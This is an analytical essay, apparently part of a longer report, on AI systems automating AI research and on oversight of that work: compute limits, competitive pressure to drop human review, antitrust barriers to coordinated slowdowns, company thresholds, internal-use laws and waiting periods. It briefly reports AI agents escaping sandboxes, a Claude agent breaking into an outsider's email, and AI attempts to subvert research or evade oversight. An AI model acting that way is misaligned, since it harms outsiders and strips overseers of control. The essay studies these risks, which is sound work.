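Cotra's extrapolation and Davidson's caution differ mostly on how labour translates into research effort, because that is the step where a shortage of chips would matter.

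### Computing power as a limit

The strong view of this limit is that extra labour barely helps unless computing power also grows faster. METR's findings count against that, since Anthropic roughly doubled its pace without faster growth in training compute. Davidson first wrote in his post that this rules out the strong view, which he had seen economists endorse. Six days later he said only that it counts against the most extreme version. The change seems right, given how uncertain the 80% figure is.

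A more moderate view, which Davidson finds more plausible, is that limited computing power will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. This is hard to test with current data. If labour and chips matter equally, as Cotra assumes, then ten times the labour gives about 3.2 times the research on the same chips, a hundred times gives 10, and a million times gives 1,000. A 3.2-fold gain is believable, but a 1,000-fold gain would require researchers to get a thousand times as much out of every experiment, or to do without most of them. Gains could level off anywhere between those two points, and a company that has only reached the lower one would not have seen this happen.

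A fixed stock of chips raises the value of $r$ needed for progress to accelerate. In the simplest case, research effort grows in step with software. But if effort depends equally on labour and chips, and the stock of chips is fixed, doubling the labour multiplies effort by only about 1.4. Each doubling of cumulative effort then takes $2^{1-r/2}$ times as long as the last, so progress accelerates only if $r$ is above 2. At an $r$ of 1.2, each doubling takes 1.32 times as long as the last, compared with 0.87 times in the simplest case. The same value of $r$ can therefore mean an explosion or a slowdown, depending on how well labour can replace experiments run on chips.

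Training a new model from scratch takes months, and useful experiments can be very expensive. Eth and Davidson considered both obstacles in 2025 and replied that better algorithms have historically made training runs and experiments more efficient, so a company could run them faster and faster on the same chips. That helps, but a company can't use the same efficiency gain twice. If a new method halves the computing power needed to train a model, the company can train an equally good one in half the time or a better one in the same time.

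Choosing better experiments can also ease the limit set by computing power. On TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing power as the best human expert to reach the same score. Better choices produce more research progress from the same chips, whereas extra programming labour mostly increases demand for chips. If AI's research taste keeps improving, estimates based only on the number of chips will overstate how much computing power limits progress.

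Davidson also raises the possibility that some algorithms work only at a larger scale than anyone has yet tried. A company with a fixed stock of chips could then have superb researchers and still be unable to discover or use the next important method. METR saw no significant bottlenecks over the coming twelve months, which is weak evidence against this, but METR isn't confident, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

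A shortage of chips could also limit what a company can run after the research succeeds. In one of Burtsev's examples, superhuman AI needs 100 times the computing power of human-level AI. If the hardware available when human-level AI arrives is eight times what that AI needs, there is no delay. If it is twice what that AI needs, the wait for more hardware adds about four years to a twelve-year transition. These numbers are again assumptions, and a better algorithm could reduce the computing power needed, but data centres and power lines take years to build regardless of what AI has discovered.

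A limit of this kind would help supervision less than one might hope. Davidson stresses that automating AI research would make progress much faster even without an explosion. In his first version, he put the increase at two to three times and added that "we can't handle that". If chips capped progress at five times the old pace, progress that used to take a year would take a little over ten weeks, slightly less time than METR spent at Anthropic.

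## Why a developer might drop human review by choice

When research speeds up and human review doesn't, a developer can either make the research wait or cut the review. It might remove people from the improvement loop because AI does their work at least as well, or because their work, though still useful, takes so long that the developer would rather save time than catch the mistakes. The bottleneck argument covers only the first case. In the second, a developer can stop using people's judgement well before AI matches it.

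The argument that competition will push developers to do this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Human review becomes the slowest step in the loop.
2. A developer that skips it moves faster than one that keeps it.
3. The harm from skipping it comes later or falls on other people.
4. So each developer has a reason to cut review, even if all of them would prefer that nobody did.

### The queue at Anthropic

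In June 2026, Anthropic called human code review a new bottleneck and expected the problem to grow. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 but about as good by mid-2026, and the company expected it to be better within a year. Anthropic expects people to stop writing code and only review it once AI writes it equally well. If AI code then becomes better, a manager would have to justify making it wait for review by people who could not have written it as well. Review can still be worthwhile because a second reader notices different things, but it is harder to defend when a release is late.

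Other developers probably have similar queues. AI writes at least three quarters of the new code at OpenAI and Google too, according to Bodkin and colleagues.

Boris Cherny's guide, *Steps of AI Adoption*, shows how a company might clear such a queue. At step 3, where Cherny placed Anthropic in July, people step in only for exceptions, and automatic reviews and controls on what goes into the agents provide the protection. At step 4, hundreds or thousands of agents run at once. The steps describe using AI more fully, so moving up counts as progress. A company could follow them and give up human approval without ever explicitly deciding to.

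Review is a bottleneck only if changes have to wait for it, so the June account of a bottleneck and the July account of management by exception can't describe the same work at the same time. They may describe different teams. If the same work instead began going ahead without a reviewer, Anthropic would be an early example of the competitive argument, but neither account shows which happened.

Some groups want to automate AI research completely. The startup Recursive openly aims to do so, and Lu and colleagues pursued the same goal in a 2026 *Nature* paper. Any developer that keeps human reviewers has to expect some competitors to see human involvement as a problem to solve.

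### What a faster rival gains

Skipping review saves little time at first. In the earlier example with ten days of review per round, skipping it would make a company about 8% faster at the start and twice as fast after 18 doublings of research effort. A company could keep its reviewers for a couple of years, sincerely intend to continue, and learn how much review slows it down only once its systems were far more capable.

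Dropping review could also slow a company down, if missed mistakes take longer to fix than the review would have taken. Weco AI's loop moved quickly without human approval because it had a good automatic test for every rewrite. The premise that a rival gains speed by dropping human review is therefore more convincing if the rival replaces its reviewers with automated checks than if it stops checking.

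The best evidence of competitive pressure comes from employees of leading AI companies. In July, more than 1,200 of them signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The statement refers to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

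In September, Amodei published an essay urging the whole industry to slow down together. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Hardly anyone has more power than Amodei to slow Anthropic down, yet even he wanted other developers to slow down too. A cynic would reply that a market leader also gains if its rivals slow down.

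### Who pays for the mistakes

A company that skips a ten-day review benefits immediately. Any harm may take months to appear, if anyone notices it at all. By then, the managers who skipped the review may have met their deadline and moved on to another project.

The harm can also reach people who had no part in the decision. The software maintainer whose email a Claude agent broke into this year didn't work for Anthropic. Bodkin and colleagues note that recent high-profile incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic involved models that weren't yet public. So a company's research can harm outsiders before they know the model exists and before safeguards that apply only at release take effect.

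But a developer does pay for some of its own mistakes. A company that cares only about money should keep a review as long as

$$p \times c \times L > D$$

where $p$ is the chance that the work contains a serious flaw, $c$ is the chance that reviewers catch it, $L$ is what the flaw would cost the company, and $D$ is what the delay costs.

Suppose a training run costs $500 million, its plan has a 4% chance of containing a flaw that would ruin the run, and reviewers catch half of such flaws. The review then saves $10 million on average, so it is worth doing if the delay costs $6 million. Now suppose better models reduce the chance of a flaw to 1%, and the reviewers, with far more to read, catch only one flaw in five. Even if the run now costs $2 billion, the review saves only $4 million on average. That is less than the delay costs, so the company would do better to skip the review.

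These numbers are invented, and the result would be different if the cost of a run rose faster than the error rate fell. But the example shows that expensive training runs, which look like the most solid reason to keep reviewers, could become a weaker reason even as the runs get more expensive. Each day of waiting will probably also lose a company more progress than it does now.

If the same flaw could also do $20 billion of damage to other people, the review would be worth $44 million to everyone combined but still only $4 million to the company, which illustrates the third premise.

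### Reasons that grow stronger or weaker

Legal liability is supposed to make a company pay for damage to others, which gives it a reason to keep human review. That reason should grow stronger as AI becomes able to do more damage. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion this spring, according to *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026). A company worth that much could lose a lot in court, but it couldn't pay for a catastrophe that cost more than the company is worth, and nobody could sue it after an AI takeover.

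The law also sets few requirements for the people who approve AI research. Bodkin and colleagues list industries in which regulators certify what people know, such as nuclear power and drug manufacturing. US banking regulators expect banks to manage the risks of their mathematical models carefully, but their 2026 guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents as too new and fast-changing. Courts often judge whether a company was careful partly by what its competitors do, so if every developer drops human review, each can more easily argue that doing so was reasonable.

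Security gives developers a more immediate reason for caution. According to a Fortune headline, OpenAI said in September that its agents had again escaped a "sandbox", a sealed-off environment meant to contain them, and that it was pausing training for a second time. So companies sometimes slow down despite competition, at least when the danger is recent and they can see it. This reason for caution grows stronger as agents become more capable, because they can do more damage if they escape. But a company worried about security may decide that automated monitors control agents better than people do. Anthropic's automated system already checks far more agent actions than any human team could.

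Staff can press for caution by speaking publicly or threatening to quit. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, compared the coming intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". A threat to quit works best when the company needs the person making it, so this pressure will probably weaken as agents take over research. Staff who want a binding commitment to human review therefore have more power to get one now than they are likely to have later.

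Public pressure could grow as people see more of what AI can do, but not all of it would favour caution. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI, and that a record third of Americans' wealth depends on the same shares. Many people who worry about AI would also lose money if its development slowed.

Security and liability seem likely to become stronger reasons for a developer to check its AI's work, but safe results would satisfy both, no matter who does the checking. The reasons to use human reviewers in particular, such as their skill at catching errors and their ability to walk out, get weaker as AI improves. A developer could therefore spend more on safety every year while employing fewer reviewers.

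### One developer's restraint

A developer that sees all this could still decide to keep its reviewers or stop training for a while. Anthropic says that one company could pause immediately but would accomplish much less than a group. Another company would take the lead, and the world would be no closer to deciding together what to do. In February, Anthropic dropped its commitment never to train a system unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Nolan reports that Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop while competitors pressed ahead. Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to be transparent and to try to match rivals' safety work. That would keep it from falling behind on safety, but no developer would raise the standard if each only matched the others.

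Axios describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither acted selfishly. Whether that description is right depends on how much of the harm from dropping review a developer expects to suffer itself. The table gives invented payoffs for a developer with one rival. The first row counts only commercial gains. In the second, the developer loses 2 points if one or both companies drop review. In the third, it loses 2 points for each company that drops review.

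| Harm the developer counts | Both keep review | Only the developer drops it | Only the rival drops it | Both drop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 points once anyone drops it | 3 | 2 | −2 | −1 |
| 2 points for each company that drops it | 3 | 2 | −2 | −3 |

In the first row, the developer does better by dropping review whatever its rival does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. In the second, it does best by copying its rival. It would keep review if it could be sure the rival would too, but it gains nothing by keeping review if the rival has already dropped it. Kaplan's remark fits this row, and so does Anthropic's statement that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In the third row, the developer does better by keeping review even when the rival has dropped it, because a second company without review adds to the danger.

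The third row seems closer to the truth for many of the risks. If two companies each run poorly supervised agents, an agent could escape from either company, or a flawed model at either could build its successor. Restraint by one developer would then help, but not enough to make everyone safe. Kaplan's view is stronger if the main danger comes from whoever reaches superintelligence first, because a company that falls behind may have no influence over how that happens. US companies and policymakers also fear that China would take the lead if the US slowed down alone.

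Keeping human review also causes much less delay than a pause, at least at first. An argument against giving up the lead doesn't justify dropping review when it takes up 8% of the time, but it could later, when review takes up half the time. A developer that relies on this argument should therefore say in advance how much delay it would accept.

If most developers would keep human review as long as the others did, they mainly need a way to check on each other. Anthropic thinks it is hard to verify even a pause in training, because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and a developer that secretly continued could take the lead. Verifying that a rival has kept human review would be harder. A company that stops training should use less electricity, but a reviewer who reads carefully and one who approves everything unread leave nearly the same records. An outside auditor would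 have to question the reviewers, as in the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose.

### The antitrust obstacle

Even developers that trusted each other could violate antitrust law by agreeing to slow down. The law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably limit competition, and companies compete partly on how quickly they improve their products. Felstead (2026) warned in June, in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, that the law might prevent the kind of coordinated pause Anthropic had raised.

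The first lawsuit came on 18 September, less than a week after Amodei's essay. Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They argue that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly backed Amodei's proposal, and that slower progress would make subscriptions less valuable. Huamani reports that the plaintiffs also cite the July staff statement as an early sign of coordination. They object if rivals "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not if a company slows down by itself.

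The suit thus challenges the kind of restraint that might work, while accepting the kind that Anthropic says accomplishes little. It may well fail, since several executives publicly praising the same essay is weak evidence of a binding deal. But Lawfare points out that just expecting trouble from antitrust enforcers can deter cautious companies from cooperating.

Amodei had anticipated the problem and suggested that the government issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. OpenAI asked Congress whether a coordinated slowdown could break antitrust law (Abdullahi, *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law*, 2026). But its chief executive, Sam Altman, said safety work needn't wait for an exemption, and Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already cooperating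 on safety measures.

The US government has shown little sympathy for AI companies' calls for an antitrust exemption. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reports that Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. Ferguson, who was giving a personal opinion, worried that new rules would protect the leading companies from challengers. A rule requiring human review could have the same effect. Anthropic could afford to have an expert read every change, but that requirement might ruin a small competitor.

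In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow AI for safety should get special protection. Most who answered opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the authorities would help, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Several suggested that companies describe their plan to the Justice Department or the FTC and ask for an opinion before acting. One warned that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards.

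The experts also disagreed about whether safety can count as a defence. Courts judge many agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. One expert argued that only benefits to competition may count, citing a 1978 Supreme Court case. The National Society of Professional Engineers had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public, and the Court rejected that defence. On this reading, developers couldn't justify an agreement to slow down just by showing that it made people safer.

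An agreement to keep human review would probably be easier to defend than an agreement to slow down, because it would be closer to a shared technical standard and each company could still work as fast as its reviewers allowed. One of the Chamber's experts thought a standard-setting organisation might be able to handle safety concerns under existing law. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, likewise thinks developers have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. But the legal risk would grow with the delay that review caused, and a requirement that halved the pace of research would look to a plaintiff much like an agreement to slow down.

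Developers could avoid most of this risk if a government required human review, since they would be obeying a law instead of making a deal. The subscribers suing them say they do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, but President Trump has rejected calls for it.

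## Company thresholds, laws and pauses against the speed of change

A law requiring human review would help only if someone saw that a company was about to stop needing people, and acted before it did. Acting in time takes three steps: noticing that the loop is closing, deciding what to do, and enforcing the decision on the company's chips and agents. AI keeps improving throughout. If some measure of its ability doubles every $D$ months, then during a response that takes $t$ months it grows by a factor of

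$$2^{t/D}$$

Time horizons double about every 3.6 months on the trend that Kinniment and colleagues measured, which gives these figures:

| Length of the response | Growth in time horizons meanwhile |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times |
| 4 months | 2.2 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | 10 times |
| 18 months | 32 times |

A model with ten times the time horizon isn't necessarily ten times as hard to control. But if a government takes a year to apply a rule written for today's systems, the systems it regulates by then will be very different.

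### Noticing a change of pace

Most people judge the pace of AI from test scores, which are imprecise. Suppose the scores can misplace a model by as much as $m$ months' worth of ordinary progress. If the pace rises to $p$ times the old one, the company's models pull ahead of the old trend by $p-1$ months' worth of progress every month. Nobody can tell this from measurement error until

$$t = \frac{m}{p-1}$$

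months have passed. If $m$ is 4, a figure chosen only for illustration, the delays are:

| New pace | Months before anyone can be sure | Progress by then, in months at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 13 | 17 |
| 2 times | 4 | 8 |
| 5 times | 1 | 5 |

A large acceleration shows up sooner, but the company always makes more than four months' worth of progress before anyone can be sure.

Better tests would reduce $m$, but the existing ones are becoming too easy. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), Anthropic kept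 its rating of the risk from automated research at "low" in August but was less confident in it, because its best task-based tests no longer distinguished between models.

Companies can also miss problems unrelated to benchmarks. According to the same blog post, Anthropic had only recently discovered an eleven-month gap in an automated filter concerning chemical and biological weapons.

### Deciding and enforcing

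Officials can act quickly when they already have the power to make a decision. In June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to Goldstein in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Legislation is slower. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which covers developers of the most capable models, in June 2025. The governor signed it that December, and it takes effect in January 2027, about 18 months after the vote.

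Enforcement may take only hours if the company is willing, since its own engineers can stop a training run. Enforcement across borders is much harder. Goldstein quotes Anthropic's remark that the inspection systems and trust behind nuclear arms treaties "took decades to build".

A company watching itself closely would probably take one to four months to notice a change, weeks or months to decide what to do, and days to enforce the decision. A government that has to pass a law first probably needs well over a year.

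### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic has already been through the first two steps. Its published safety framework ties its safeguards to thresholds, including one for AI R&D automation. The version that took effect on 8 July, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), gives two ways to meet that threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes both.

One is to have a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is about pace, and it has three conditions:

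- Anthropic observes or expects its AI to improve as much in a year as it would in two at the baseline pace.
- AI's automation of research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or chips.
- The trend, if it continued, would probably lead to even greater acceleration.

Anthropic uses a demanding baseline, comparing its pace of progress both with what it would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest progress it ever sustained without that help. The policy also states that doubling the pace of progress is different from doubling researchers' productivity.

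Anthropic took nearly four months to settle whether it had met the threshold:

| Date in 2026 | Days after 15 July | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 15 July | 0 | Date of the models that METR later judged |
| 14 August | 30 | Anthropic publishes a risk report putting the acceleration below a factor of 2 |
| 26 October | 103 | Anthropic files to sell shares and warns that it may recognise an acceleration only afterwards |
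| 2 November | 110 | Anthropic adds that this has happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | 113 | METR publishes its review of the August report |
| 10 November | 118 | Anthropic declares the threshold met |

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold. METR had read a private version of the August report, in which Anthropic was less confident than in the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes Anthropic's private view that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from Anthropic's figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

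That criticism is fair. Nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, so the public statement presented something close to a coin toss as a finding. But METR didn't conclude that Anthropic had crossed the line in July, and most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

In its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic based the declaration of 10 November on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the earlier one is about a single model, while the declaration is about where the research is heading.

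The 118 days therefore don't reliably measure how late Anthropic was. If its pace passed the threshold in July, the declaration came about four months late, and time horizons would have roughly doubled in those months. If the pace hadn't yet doubled by November, the declaration came early, as a threshold based on expectations is meant to allow. Cotra thought on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

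By mid-August, after about a month, Anthropic had noticed that it might have crossed the threshold. It then took nearly three months to decide whether it had. More data might not have made that decision much faster, since the company had more data than anyone else and its staff still disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

Anthropic may also be a poor guide to other developers. It chose its own threshold, gave METR access and published a 186-page report. A more secretive company could take far longer or never tell anyone. A much bigger jump in pace would also be easier to recognise than one of around a factor of two.

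### After the declaration

In the November filing, Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. Its policy doesn't call for a pause. Zinner describes the main plan, an "eyes on everything" state in which the company records all critical AI development and uses AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. Anthropic also plans ambitious security research, more systematic tests of its models' alignment, and further risk reports that outsiders would review. The policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following them alone.

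These measures could make supervision by exception work better, but none of them makes the improvement loop wait for a person. The first version of the policy, from 2023, was stricter. It committed Anthropic to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Anthropic dropped that commitment when it rewrote the policy this February.

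The next dated step is a policy framework on the pace of AI development, which Anthropic plans to produce by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). That is six months after the July models, long enough for time horizons to triple. The company also has a strong commercial reason to keep going. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the original filing to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", and that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

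Oddly, the news also came out in a stock-market filing. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A company selling shares can face lawsuits if it hides a serious risk from investors, and that risk of lawsuits may have done more than any AI law to get the information out. Anthropic revised the relevant paragraph twice in 15 days. A developer that isn't selling shares to the public doesn't face the same pressure.

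Even so, outsiders can't check the declaration. The filing doesn't identify the future models or give the expected acceleration, and Anthropic removed its forecasts of future models' scores from METR's published assessment. Using expectations lets a company act sooner, but everyone else has to rely on forecasts they can't see. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the evidence.

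### Thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have set similar thresholds in their frameworks. The table uses OpenAI's April 2025 version and Google DeepMind's February 2025 version.

| Developer | Pace of progress | Ability to replace researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Twice the baseline, plausibly because of AI | One model could replace all its research scientists and engineers |
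| OpenAI ("Critical" level) | A new generation of model takes a fifth as long as in 2024, for several months | A superhuman AI research scientist |
| Google DeepMind | Substantially faster, for example twice the rate of 2020 to 2024 | AI could do all the work of any team at Google that improves AI |

OpenAI's pace threshold is by far the highest. OpenAI's example is a generational improvement that takes four weeks. If the "several months" this pace must last means three, OpenAI would go through about three generations, or 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace, before meeting the threshold. The alternative test, a superhuman research scientist, might give an earlier warning, but someone would have to recognise such a system when it appeared. OpenAI also set a lower level, "High", for AI that helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would.

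OpenAI said it would halt further development at its higher threshold, "Critical", until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level. Anthropic's threshold comes sooner and requires less of the company. A company progressing at twice its previous pace would meet Anthropic's threshold but remain far below the one at which OpenAI promised to stop.

The baselines differ too. If a company's progress had sped up by half in 2025 for reasons unrelated to AI, it would need to reach three times its earlier pace to meet a threshold like Anthropic's, which uses the fastest progress made without AI as its baseline, but only twice its earlier pace to meet Google DeepMind's. Two companies with the same speed-up could therefore honestly report different results, one that it had met its threshold and the other that it had not.

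Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Field, Douglas and Krueger in which 14 of 25 AI researchers ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. Several were sceptical that effective red lines could be defined for it. One said that the more concrete a red line is, "the more decoupled it becomes from the abstract intelligence explosion risk".

Anthropic's two tests illustrate the problem. It is fairly easy to say that no current model could replace the whole research staff, but a company could speed up enormously before that changed. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR objected that the argument overlooked this possibility. The test based on pace covers that case, but a company can spend months arguing over a figure like 1.97. The survey included only 25 people, so it can't show what the field as a whole thinks, but the comment describes this year's events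 well.

A company could use a concrete measure to trigger an investigation without treating it as the definition of danger. For instance, it could agree to call in outside evaluators when AI leads 40% of its research. The threshold would be arbitrary, but deciding whether the company had crossed it would not take months.

### Laws on internal use

Bodkin and colleagues point out that rules that apply when a company releases a model miss the risks of automated research, because developers use new models internally first. Brinsa notes that METR found it useful to know when each model became available to most Anthropic employees. That date can come well before the model's release, and some models are never released.

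California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has covered developers' internal use of their models since January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework that addresses, among other things, catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers, and their reports could alert outsiders to a problem before the next summary is due.

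SB 53 covers catastrophes, which it defines by deaths, injuries and property damage, so a company doesn't reach any legal limit by doubling the speed of its research. The state can't use the law to stop a training run or to require that a person approve each new model, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. The summaries come three months apart, which is nearly one doubling of time horizons, so one could be badly out of date before the next arrived.

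The law also requires a large developer to follow its own framework. This gives company thresholds some legal force, but also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer that had promised to pause could break the law by carrying on, a risk it would have avoided by promising only to publish a report. Developers can also rewrite their frameworks, as long as they publish and explain the changes.

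New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's law closely, so it should cover internal use to a similar extent. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The shorter deadline would speed up the response to an agent that escapes, but not to a self-improvement loop that closes without any incident.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks the developers that sign it to assess serious risks, such as loss of control, throughout a model's life, including during development. But the duties in the AI Act, which the code helps companies meet, mostly apply only to models placed on the European market, and the Act exempts research and testing before then. A developer that kept its best model for its own researchers would have a good argument that much of the Act didn't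 apply. If the developer later sold a product built on that model, regulators would learn about the model after it had already helped build its successor.

GovAI says that companies' own frameworks were a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the EU. This helps explain why the laws are better at making companies describe their precautions than at limiting the speed of change.

### Measuring the oversight gap

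Laws and thresholds depend on measurements. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has automated research and how well people can still supervise it. They define the "oversight gap" as the oversight the research needs minus the oversight it gets.

Automation can increase both the amount of review a company does and the amount it leaves undone. Suppose a company's research needs 1,000 hours of review a week and gets 600, leaving a gap of 400 hours. If AI doubles the amount of work to review, and better tools let reviewers do 50% more, the research needs 2,000 hours' worth of review and gets 900. The gap has grown to 1,100 hours, but a company that reported only how much review it did would appear to be improving.

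Chan and colleagues recommend that companies begin with the measures that are easiest to collect:

- how often they use AI in high-stakes decisions
- how researchers spend their time
- what their AI systems have permission to do

Other metrics take more work, such as counting the times AI has tried to subvert the research, or looking back at serious defects to see whether anyone reviewed them. Companies could also track how much research money goes to computing instead of people. No single number is reliable, but some combinations would be alarming. For example, a company would have good reason to slow down if AI were making more high-stakes decisions while defects in its work were rising.

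Some of this information is commercially sensitive, so governments could collect it in confidence, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect companies' secrets but could hide a sharp change at one company. If AI leads 20% of the research at each of three companies, and the figure at one then jumps to 80%, the average rises only to 40%, so a government would also need the individual figures.

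Anthropic has started publishing its own measures of how much of its research AI carries out, how well it oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. It also promised to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. This could considerably shorten the first step of a response, because evaluators already inside the company wouldn't have to start from nothing each time. METR's team needed 78 days there and another week to publish.

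The terms of access matter as much as the presence of evaluators. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Anthropic had the right to veto publication but didn't use it. By November, METR could at least disclose when Anthropic had removed something and whether its conclusions depended on it. If an embedded evaluator saw a self-improvement loop closing but couldn't tell anyone outside the company, only the company could respond sooner.

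Bodkin and colleagues object that none of these metrics has a threshold that requires anyone to act. They propose comprehension audits partly because a failed audit has a definite consequence. But the metrics and the audits would work together, since auditors could use a sudden change in a metric to decide where to look.

### Waiting periods and computing caps

A few proposals would slow the self-improvement loop directly, giving people more time to notice what is happening and decide how to respond. In July, AI company staff asked in "Pacing the Frontier" for tools that would make enforcement faster because they would be ready in advance. The statement doesn't specify who would decide to use them, or when.

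*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) opposes a general pause but proposes principles for legislation. Developers would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and have evaluators on site, and the government could block risky training. After making a much stronger model, a developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

The waiting period is the part aimed most directly at self-improvement, because it applies to internal use. It also sets a minimum length for each round of improvement. However fast its AI became, a company could put at most six much stronger models to work on its research in a year with a 60-day wait, and at most four with a 90-day wait. The length of the wait also matters for supervision. METR took 85 days from starting at Anthropic to publishing, which would fit within a 90-day wait but not a 60-day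 one.

A company could get round the rule by improving its models in small steps. If "much stronger" meant twice as good by some measure, two models in a row could each be 1.5 times as good as the one before. Neither would trigger a wait, but the second would be 2.25 times as good as the model the company started with. To prevent this, the rule would have to compare each model with the last one that went through a wait. It would also need to cover improvements to the code around a model, which is all that the Weco AI loop changed.

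The wait wouldn't stop research either, because the previous model could keep working at full speed. A company might come out of a 90-day wait with its next model half built. This makes the proposal easier for companies to accept but less effective at slowing them down. The main benefit would be that people had time to study each model before its work went into the next one.

According to Bodkin and colleagues, the AI Futures Project proposes a similar compulsory delay before a developer can use a model for AI research. The project, whose forecasts put a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, would also cap the computing power that developers use to make AI more capable. A cap has a practical advantage, because chips are expensive, use a lot of electricity and come from few suppliers.

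A cap on chips would have to keep tightening, though. If labour and chips matter equally, research grows with the square root of each, so halving the chips cuts research by only about 29%. If AI then multiplies the company's research labour by ten, the company does 2.2 times as much research as it did before the cap. To hold research at its original pace, the government would have to cut the chips to a tenth of their original number. Fewer chips would also leave less room to run AI researchers, so a cap might slow research more than this, but a limit that seemed strict at first could still become loose within a year.

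Companies could also argue about which chips count. Because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable, a company could describe its research as safety work. It could also run the research on computers meant for customers. Inspectors would need to see what the chips were running as well as how many there were.

### China and the charge of regulatory capture

Any rule that binds only American companies could give China the lead. Goldstein thinks China may be the greatest obstacle to a coordinated slowdown, and notes that Anthropic's June report on self-improvement did not mention China. He also thinks a pause would not be feasible unless governments could monitor the supply of chips.

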